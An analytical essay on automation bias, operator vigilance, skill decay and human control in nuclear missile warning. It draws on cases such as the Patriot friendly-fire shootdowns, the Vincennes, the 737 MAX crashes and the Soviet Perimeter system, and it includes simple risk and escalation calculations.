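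*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), supervised by Leveson, treats the accident as a failure of the whole system, because operators' errors depend on the conditions in which they work. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army partly blamed 12 years of training that had focused on ballistic missiles at the expense of keeping track of aircraft. Automation bias explains some of what happened, but even a crew that doubted the computer would have had trouble correcting it without another source of information.

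### How Aegis crews use automation

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can also fire automatically. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how its crews decide in advance which kinds of track the system may engage and how much it may do without them, and adjust these rules to the ship's surroundings. They reserve fully automatic firing for attacks that people could not handle in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, was using general criteria that nobody had adapted to Iraq.

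Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. One of their three case studies compares Army and Navy air defence. The comparison supports their argument, but it can't show how much the Navy's practice helps, because an Aegis ship also has a large crew, several sensors and a captain on board, while the Patriot battery had an improvised radio link to its headquarters.

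Human control also failed to prevent the worst Aegis accident. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew thought a fighter was about to attack. The investigators concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The airliner might have been saved if the crew had trusted the machine's data more, the opposite of what might have saved the Tornado.

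### How closely these cases resemble missile warning

Like the Patriot crews, nuclear warning crews have minutes or less to judge a rare event, and they depend on software to identify what the sensors have detected. They may also mistake agreement between connected systems for independent confirmation. The similarity is greatest when duty officers decide whether an alarm is credible.

The Patriot cases are poor evidence for the probability of a mistaken nuclear launch. A Patriot crew that accepted a false alarm could fire by itself, and believed that it would be hit if it didn't. A NORAD crew can't launch anything, and more senior officers and the president must also believe the alarm before a launch. Warning crews also have two kinds of sensor to compare and a secure connection to other command posts.

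Past incidents are evidence of what training can do. The American crews who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 knew their equipment well and found clear contradictions in the data. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their equipment, and the software gave them consistent results. Operators of a modern warning system that merges its data and rarely makes mistakes could be in a position closer to that of the Patriot crews.

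### A better machine with a more trusting crew

A reduction in false alarms lowers the risk of a mistaken launch only if people don't become much more willing to believe the alarms that remain. The risk depends on both:

accepted false alarms per year = false alarms per year × share that people accept

In this hypothetical example, "accept" means that officers and leaders treat a false alarm as a real attack.

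| Machine | False alarms per year | Share accepted | Accepted false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Ten times better | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Ten times better | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 |
| Ten times better | 0.01 | 20% | 0.002 |

If people treat the new machine's alarms as sceptically as the old one's, the risk falls tenfold. If they accept 20 per cent of its false alarms, the risk is twice what it was with the old machine. The new machine reduces the risk only if people reject more than 90 per cent of its false alarms.

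Nobody has measured these acceptance rates for nuclear warning. The students in Skitka's study followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, but they had little at stake and no chain of senior officers checking their work. The calculation shows how sceptical operators would need to be of a better machine, but not whether they would be that sceptical in practice.

Leaders could reasonably accept alarms somewhat more readily if false alarms became rarer. In the earlier base-rate example, a tenfold cut in false alarms raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1 to about 9 per cent. A leader should take such an alarm more seriously, even though it would still probably be false.

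A crew could eliminate the risk of accepting a false alarm by rejecting every alarm, including a real one. Training that only makes crews more sceptical leads to more missed attacks, as raising the alarm threshold does. To reduce both errors, crews need to learn which evidence distinguishes a false alarm from an attack, and have access to it.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

The best-supported form of training lets people experience the machine's mistakes instead of only telling them that it makes some. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process using a diagnostic aid. Participants who had encountered false diagnoses in training later checked more of the information behind the aid's recommendations. They still didn't check everything they should have, and the experiment was too small to show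 how well the training prevents the rare error of following a wrong recommendation.

A warning service could easily include false alarms in its exercises, and the British inquiry's criticism of Patriot training suggests it should. Instructors could simulate a corrupted message, an unfamiliar rocket or two systems that share a fault, so that crews practise looking for contradictions.

Warnings and reminders are less effective. In another experiment, Skitka trained 144 students on the same simulator, alone or in pairs. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This is a useful reduction, but the training did not reduce omission errors. Neither kind of error became significantly less common when the aid displayed the word "Verify" with each instruction, or when a second person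 helped monitor the system. A second person watching a warning screen may therefore add less protection than officials expect.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it may suggest the wrong cause and lead to the wrong remedy. They studied how people miss problems when using alerting systems, including one in health care, and argue that training and new procedures do not address all the causes. For example, if a display hides the evidence that an operator needs, making operators more conscientious won't solve the problem.

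### Accountability, uncertainty and judging first

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability as a remedy, but making airline pilots accountable for their decisions in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers made that comparison only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence they had expected but that was not there. An officer who wrongly accepted an alarm might therefore sincerely report having confirmed it.

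Accountability could also make nuclear warning officers less cautious. An officer who expects blame for either a missed attack or a false alarm has a reason to pass the decision to superiors and cite the machine's output as justification.

Showing the machine's uncertainty has had mixed results. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, some participants learned that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. The more reassuring description increased the share of answers that people changed by less than 2 percentage points, so a general label evidently does little. In Skitka's engine scenario, students responded sensibly when they saw the reliability of two conflicting sources side by side. Showing satellite and radar results separately could help warning officers in the same way, but the officers would not have trustworthy reliability figures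 for unfamiliar events.

Operators could also form a judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this in every round and usually kept their original answer. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, against more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show that judging first reduces automation bias.

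It would also be difficult in missile warning, where the operator usually looks at an event because the software has already flagged it. A more practical version would have the satellite and radar crews record their assessments before seeing each other's. This would prevent them from reinforcing each other's judgements, as the Patriot crews did on 2 April 2003. It would add little delay if both crews worked at the same time, although they would lose any benefit from consulting each other at the start.

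### Why it is hard to train doubt

An operator who often overrules a very accurate machine will usually be wrong. Suppose the software sorts 99.9 per cent of tracks correctly, an operator working alone sorts 95 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree about roughly 5 per cent of tracks, and the operator will be right in only about 2 per cent of those disagreements. The operator will learn from experience to defer to the software, which is sensible for routine tracks.

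Operators should not extend that trust to an alarm of nuclear attack, because real attacks are so rare that a system that judges nearly every track correctly could still be wrong about nearly every alarm. Instructors can explain this in an afternoon, and it may be the most useful thing a crew could learn about the system. General knowledge of AI may also help. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI, although he thinks nuclear stability will depend mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate after an attack.

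But daily work will do little to reinforce the lesson. If serious false alarms occur once in 10 years on average, about 74 per cent of three-year tours of duty will pass without one. If they occur once in 100 years, the figure rises to 97 per cent. Almost everyone on duty would then have seen the system give thousands of correct answers and never seen it falsely report an attack.

Crews would have to get the missing experience from exercises. If the exercises matched the odds in the base-rate example, crews would have to reject the alarm in 99 out of 100. They would get little practice in responding to an attack and might learn to dismiss alarms without checking them. Instructors can avoid this by using a more even mix of simulated attacks and false alarms, and by grading crews on what they check. Even then, some well-trained crews will hesitate over a real attack, and a state that plans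 to launch within minutes has a strong reason to train them not to hesitate.

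## Can people take over when the automation fails?

An officer who rightly distrusts an alarm still has to find out what the sensors have detected, without the software that normally does this. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist whose main subject was industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why such a takeover is harder than designers tend to assume.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operators, including dealing with any failure of the automation. Operators used to keep their skills by running the plant, but now they mostly watch it and have less skill as a result. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this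 experience.

She also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more data than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in training. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to look for places where these problems persisted.

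The Space Force's track-sorting software could create the same problem. If it hid 80 per cent of the false tracks, crews would practise on about 1,300 events a month instead of 6,500, and would see far fewer of the ordinary tracks from which operators learn what normal looks like.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on long patrols missed signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second and, 12 times every half hour, jumped two steps. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The rate rose only slightly over the rest of the two-hour test.

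Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to support her claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's observers were still catching more than 70 per cent of the signals at the end of their watch. But they had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, and a warning officer may wait years for a serious alarm.

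The usual remedy is an audible alarm, which doesn't depend on anyone watching the screen. Rautenbach makes a similar case for using AI in early warning, where the analysts' work is taxing and boring. This helps, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would after a long period without trouble. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

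### Rare targets

In Mackworth's test the signal vanished at once, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists study images that stay on the screen until they choose to move on. People still miss rare things in such images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects, in a task resembling airport baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

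Fleck and Mitroff reproduced this effect with 20 observers in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. The half who had a key for correcting their previous answer missed far fewer rare targets. Many had evidently seen the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Michael Van Wert, Wolfe and Horowitz later found that a correction key didn't remove the effect in harder searches.

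The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists read the same cancer images during normal clinical work and in a set where cancers were common. The lowest detection rates come from a game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

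| Search | Targets missed when more common | Targets missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, 2005 experiment | 7% (in half of images) | 30% (in 1% of images) |
| Tools, no correction key | 10% (in half of images) | 31% (in 2% of images) |
| Tools, with correction key | 4% (in half of images) | 10% (in 2% of images) |
| Breast cancers, expert readers | 12% (test set) | 30% (clinical work) |
| Illegal items in the luggage game | 8% (above 1%) | 73% (below 0.15%) |

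*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a long search to ask whether they were thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the effect. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever target was rarer even when the total number of targets stayed the same, which a general loss of attention can't explain. Shorter watches should therefore prevent some misses but not all.

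In missile warning, people's tendency to miss rare targets mainly increases the risk of missing an attack. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both false alarms and correct detections, because people become less willing to report a target. But when an officer is checking the software's classifications, the rare target is a software error, and missing it could mean accepting a false alarm.

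Filtering could help. About one track in 1,200 is now real, which is below the upper limit of one in 667 for the rarest items in the luggage game. Removing 80 per cent of the false tracks would raise the proportion to about one in 240. The crew would still see only about five real events a month, so filtering will help less if people respond to how often targets appear over time rather than to their proportion.

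### Losing track of the situation

Someone who does a job by hand builds up a picture of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, which psychologists call situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that manual plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has to act in less time than that must decide without it.

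In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails, using a navigation task and an expert system that recommended routes. They compared five levels of control, from people who made every decision themselves to people who only watched the system. After the system failed, people who had relied on it more took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. The level of automation had a rank correlation of −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1, with both performance after the failure and situation awareness.

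The passive participants perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but were worse at understanding what those facts meant. Giving a warning crew the raw sensor feeds may therefore not be enough if its members rarely have to interpret them.

### Skills that fade

The best-known recent evidence on skill decay comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only the three months before the AI's introduction and the three months after.

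The fall is large, but the study wasn't a randomised experiment. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations that used AI, which was also below the earlier rate. Something other than lost skill, such as a change in the patients, may therefore explain part of the decline. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how fast skills decay.

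Warning crews could be more vulnerable than these doctors, who at least kept doing colonoscopies. An officer may never have had to judge a serious alarm without software.

### Better on ordinary days, worse on bad ones

These mechanisms suggest a trade-off between routine performance and performance after the automation fails, which Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of each system by degree of automation, which was higher if the system did more of a given task or took over a later stage, such as recommending an action instead of only displaying information. More automation was generally associated with better routine performance (average rank correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29).

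The result for breakdowns is less certain than the one for routine work. It comes from only nine of the experiments, and in four of those more automation did not make performance worse. Performance during breakdowns seemed most likely to suffer when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. If that holds for nuclear warning, a program that recommended a response would be riskier in this respect than one that only sorted tracks.

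Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested their claim, although they accepted that the original analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. ("DOA" means degree of automation, and "lumberjack" refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder.) In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could predict performance in a complex system from such data, and cited Perrow's view that complex technology differs in kind from simple technology.

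Their objection matters here because a warning centre is much more like a power plant than a student experiment. Designers can reasonably guard against the trade-off, but nobody knows how large it is for trained crews.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

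On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down soon after it took off from Jakarta. The captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made weaker corrections. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

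Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot's help, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail surface and landed safely.

After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for switching off the motor. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed it, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface with the hand wheel. They apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

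The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

The pilots in these accidents were flying by hand and struggling to control the aircraft throughout, so inattention and lost skill explain the accidents poorly. The Lion Air crew's main difficulty was diagnosis, because they had minutes to identify a function they had never heard of while handling several alarms. The Ethiopian crew had the procedure, but it wasn't enough in the conditions they faced.

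A warning crew could face a similar problem, with a similar number of minutes to respond, if software changed how it merged or ranked sensor data without the crew's knowledge. But unlike the pilots, who had to act to survive, a crew that can't make sense of an alarm can report low confidence and leave the decision to others. The pilots could also feel whether each correction worked, whereas a crew that rejects an alarm can check that decision only against other sensors and may not learn whether it was right until the predicted time of impact.

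A warning crew cannot "fly by hand" as a pilot can, because nobody can turn thousands of heat readings into tracks by eye. To take over, the crew has to go back to the separate satellite and radar reports, call the sensor sites and compare the answers. Designers have to preserve those sources, because even a skilled crew cannot take over without them.

### Practice by hand and shared tasks

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Warning crews could practice during their shifts fairly easily. An officer could sort a sample of the day's tracks without seeing the software's labels, then compare the results. This would maintain the officer's skill and regularly check the software. If the software sorted the same tracks in parallel, an officer's mistake would do no harm.

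Crews could also keep more of the work during live operations. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots used a system that located and identified a target, then either fired by itself or left the weapon release to them. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that its 30 participants recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them.

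Sharing the work with a computer can make performance worse, though. In a study Bainbridge cited, operators with a computer aid did worse overall because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In missile warning, it would make sense for software to collect and display the evidence and for officers to write the assessment. The officers would probably take longer than a program, and a state that plans to launch on warning has few minutes to give them.

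### Unannounced test alarms

Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Once screeners spot it, the system tells them it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method on students looking for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 test targets to 250 ordinary searches improved detection of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms.

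This success is notable because most other remedies have failed, including forced delays and feedback on which parts of the screen a person hasn't examined. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version, which used bursts of frequent targets, did increase false alarms. A warning service would have to measure that side effect before adopting the method.

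In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for two letters, and found that tests helped mainly with the letter used most often in the tests. Test alarms for a nuclear attack would therefore have to look like a nuclear attack. But more realistic tests are more likely to be mistaken for a real attack. In November 1979, aircraft took off in response to exercise data, although nobody had intended to surprise the crews.

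A surprise drill did deceive someone in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the words "this is not a drill". The officer on duty, who later said he had believed the message, sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The officer had no weapons to launch, but a procedure meant to prepare staff for a real attack failed to prevent his mistake.

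Frequent tests could also teach crews to assume that every alarm is a test. If a service ran one surprise test a month and had one serious false alarm every 10 years, it would run 120 tests for each false alarm. An officer could reasonably guess "test" each time without looking at the evidence, and would then be slow to respond to an attack. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often will also make operators stop trusting it.

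Other countries may misread drills too. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the procedures for nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer. Rautenbach writes that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real first strike and prepared their nuclear forces. Soviet forces did take some precautions, but historians such as Simon Miles dispute that the Soviet Union came close to war.

A safer compromise is to hide single test tracks among an operator's routine work and have the software remove them before they can reach anyone else. Exercises that simulate a full attack should run on separate equipment, with everyone told in advance. Surprise would be most useful in these exercises, but a crew that mistook a drill for a real attack could do far more harm than an unprepared crew.

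### What crews can practise

Crews can become good at tasks that occur often or that instructors can reproduce accurately. They can learn to sort tracks by hand, compare satellite and radar reports, and spot messages that contradict each other. They can also learn what each automatic function does and how to switch it off. Simple changes to their equipment could help too, such as a key that recalls a track they have just dismissed.

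Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses for faults nobody has foreseen, since a simulator can't reproduce an unknown fault. Instructors can still surprise trainees with faults the instructors already know about. A crew trained this way should cope better with a new fault, but no exercise can show how much better, or whether the crew will find the answer in time.

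Nobody can practise on a real nuclear attack, so crews learn what one looks like from simulations, as the software does. If both learn from the same simulations, they will be wrong in the same ways. Instructors can reduce this risk by varying the simulated attacks and having people outside the software team design them. The designers would still be guessing how an enemy would attack and which sensors would survive.

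## Does faster processing give leaders more time to decide?

A crew that distrusts its software needs minutes to compare the separate sensor reports, and the leader then needs time to hear the result. Supporters of automation, including Horowitz and colleagues, think machines can free up those minutes. Their argument holds only if machines assess a warning faster than people do, and the leader gets the time saved and uses it to check the warning.

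### How many minutes could machines save?

Computers form tracks and compare data much faster than people do, but computation takes up little of the time between a launch and a decision. A radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, however fast the software is. Officers also have to join the conference, and someone has to explain the situation to the president.

The table uses the time budget from the first section, with invented figures for the human steps. It assumes that the satellites detect the launch at once and that the leader waits for radar only if the missile is land-based.

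| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | Submarine missile, 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available before the last moment to decide | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Crews assess the warning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Officers convene and brief the leader | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision time | 3 | 3 | None |
| Decision time if assessment were instant | 5 | 5 | None |

In the first two cases, the extra two minutes are a real benefit because they increase the decision time by two-thirds. In Barrett and colleagues' model, with their most likely value for how long an alarm takes to resolve, about 42 per cent of alarms would outlast a decision time of three minutes and about 24 per cent would outlast five. In the last case, the leader has no time to decide even if the software works instantly.

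Automation can also save time after the decision, by shortening the roughly seven minutes that the missiles need to get away. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russia and the United States, which don't aim their missiles at each other in peacetime, can restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But any step removed from the launch procedure may also have been a safeguard. Russian missiles reportedly revert to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could hit the United States.

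Saving a minute after the decision helps more than saving one before it. Assessing the warning a minute sooner gives the leader longer to consider the same evidence, but if the missiles can launch a minute sooner after the order, the leader can decide a minute later, when the radars may have detected more or may still be detecting nothing.

### What uses up the saved time

New weapons may take away the time that automation saves. *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (Clingendael Spectator, 2021) attributes calls for automated retaliation partly to hypersonic missiles, which it predicts will "severely compress" the time available to respond. These include gliders that a rocket accelerates to high speed and releases to manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere.

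A hypersonic glider leaves leaders less time to decide than an ordinary ICBM warhead does, although it is no faster and infrared satellites can still see its rocket take off. It flies lower, so ground radars detect it later, and it can turn, so its target stays uncertain for longer.

General O'Shaughnessy was talking about this threat when he called for people to be on the loop instead of in it. FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’* reports that he said this at a Senate hearing on 13 February 2020, while arguing for a network that could detect a threat with one sensor and engage it with a weapon elsewhere. He was discussing detection and defence, not nuclear retaliation, and he said AI was still a long way from being used to alert the military to incoming threats. A supervisor who fails to stop an interceptor launched by mistake may cause a tragedy, as the Patriot crews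 did, but not a nuclear war. O'Shaughnessy's argument is therefore reasonable for some kinds of missile defence but much weaker for a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

His other answers that day suggest that gaps in sensor coverage, which faster software can't fill, were a bigger constraint than processing speed. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Northern Command* (2020), a senator asked whether he had adequate sensors to detect something coming over the Arctic, and he replied, "We do not, sir." He wanted more sensors in space because a glider is hard to follow throughout its flight.

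Governments may also use the saved time to respond sooner instead of deliberating longer. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, who found that Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack than about a false alarm. China is investing in AI decision aids partly so that its forces can identify such an attack and respond faster. A state with these priorities might use two saved minutes to launch two minutes earlier.

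### When approval stops being control

Requiring a president to approve every launch protects against a machine's error only if the president has time to consider a different answer and has some information that the machine didn't supply. Official pledges to keep a human in the loop don't require either.

A series of sensible improvements can leave leaders with control in name only. Engineers merge the sensor reports so that officers don't have to compare them. They add a confidence score because the merged picture is complicated, and then a list of suitable responses because time is short. The president then sees one assessment, a few options and a countdown. Agreeing takes a moment, but disagreeing could take minutes because someone has to reopen the data and find a reason, so shorter deadlines favour accepting the machine's answer.

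Having a person on the loop makes this worse, because doing nothing counts as consent. Suppose the software acts after 30 seconds unless a supervisor stops it, but the supervisor needs two minutes to compare the satellite and radar reports. The supervisor can still stop it in time, but has to guess whether to do so.

The wording on a display can also reduce a person's control. In 1983 Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellites had measured only a flash, and that a display reading "flash" would have been less likely to encourage automation bias. Crews would then have to work out for themselves what the flash meant, which would give them more control but take longer.

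A government could test whether its leaders have real control by running exercises in which they receive confident assessments of attack, some of them false, under the actual time limit. If they approved a launch almost as often when the assessment was false as when it was true, their approval would add almost no protection against false alarms.

### A confident machine and a cautious leader

Uncertainty has often given people a reason to wait. In 1979 and 1980, gaps and contradictions in the data gave officers reason to check further before doing anything irreversible. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, James Johnson thinks AI could weaken this restraint. He suggests the main danger of AI may be that people are tempted to act confidently in situations that call for caution. He also expects people to treat a machine as an authority once it has performed well in complex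 wargames.

This is plausible, but there is very little evidence about leaders. Johnson relies mostly on research about operators and on general psychology, but a head of government has advisers who may disagree with the machine. The closest historical case is the Soviet RYaN programme. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders may have found its numbers especially credible because many of them had trained as engineers. This is an interpretation of the leaders' backgrounds, and nobody has compared their reactions with those of leaders without that training.

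Uncertain leaders do not always wait. In their Clingendael Spectator article, Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt criticise opponents of automation for trusting human judgement uncritically. Behavioural research has found that some people take greater risks when every option looks bad. A president who believes that the silo missiles are about to be destroyed might gamble on launching them because the warning is unclear. A machine that correctly identified the warning as a false alarm with high confidence would help in that situation.

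Greater certainty is therefore useful if it is justified, but engineers can't check that for an attack.

Even with a perfect display, few people would reason well under such a deadline. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time. Having five minutes instead of three would help, but it would still be less than the six minutes he thought inadequate.

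### Two fast systems facing each other

Each side watches the other and prepares for what it might do, so the speed of one side's warning system can affect how its adversary behaves. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the "premium on haste", meaning the advantage of striking first, or of retaliating very quickly if the other side strikes first. He considered it the greatest source of danger that peace would turn into all-out war, because it gives both governments a reason to act before they are sure.

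Launch on warning is a plan for retaliating very quickly, and automation could make it quicker. If one state can launch within a few minutes of an alarm, its rival has more reason to fear that a false alarm will set off an attack, and may shorten its own response time. A state readying its missiles to launch under attack might also appear to be preparing a first strike, as Horowitz and colleagues note. The other side's software could report this as a sign of attack, and its forces could raise their readiness in response.

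A simple model shows what speed adds. Suppose that each side responds to a rise in the other's readiness by raising its own by a fraction *k* of that amount. If one side raises its readiness by one unit because of an error, its total increase after many rounds will be:

1 + *k*² + *k*⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*²)

When *k* is 0.5, the total is only 1.3 units and the crisis settles down. When *k* is 0.9, the total is 5.3 units. When *k* is 1 or more, readiness keeps rising until something stops it. Faster machines don't necessarily change *k*, but they shorten each round. If each round lasts an hour, ten rounds take ten hours, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. If each lasts a minute, ten rounds take ten minutes.

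The "flash crash" of May 2010 is a real example of fast systems reacting to each other. Automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes, as Schwartz and Horowitz recall. Regulators found that a five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and most prices soon recovered. No outside authority can impose a pause on two nuclear rivals, and neither can reverse a launch.

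The best-known experiment on military systems is a RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020). It was set in a future confrontation in East Asia, where the United States, China and their neighbours had widely adopted autonomous weapons. Players directed the forces and chose how much independence to give the machines, partly to signal resolve. The machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

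The result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how likely it is to occur. It comes from a single exploratory game about conventional forces, not nuclear warning, and the autonomous weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on the designers' assumptions. The most useful finding is that players gave machines more independence as a signal, so governments might accept a loss of control in a crisis that they would reject in peacetime.

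### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists, by contrast, think automation can give leaders less reason to hurry by assuring them that retaliation will follow even if they are killed.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter for roughly this purpose. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would activate it in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, which accounts put at about 15 minutes to an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in a protected bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country, transmitting launch codes to the missile silos.

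Much about Perimeter remains uncertain. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union investigated and perhaps developed such a system but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. According to Johnson, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter exists and is operational, but its capabilities are unknown. Russia insists that a person always remains in control.

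The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. But former officers said that it was meant to influence their own leaders by relieving the pressure to use the missiles or lose them. The logic is easier to see with a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *L* the loss from waiting if it is, and *M* the harm from launching by mistake. Launching at once makes sense only if

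*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *M*, or *p* > *M* / (*L* + *M*)

If a leader considers waiting during a real attack as harmful as launching by mistake, launching requires a probability of attack above 50 per cent. If guaranteed retaliation reduces the loss from waiting to a tenth of the harm from a mistaken launch, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. In the earlier example of a grave crisis, where an alarm had a 54 per cent chance of being real, this leader would launch only if retaliation were not guaranteed.

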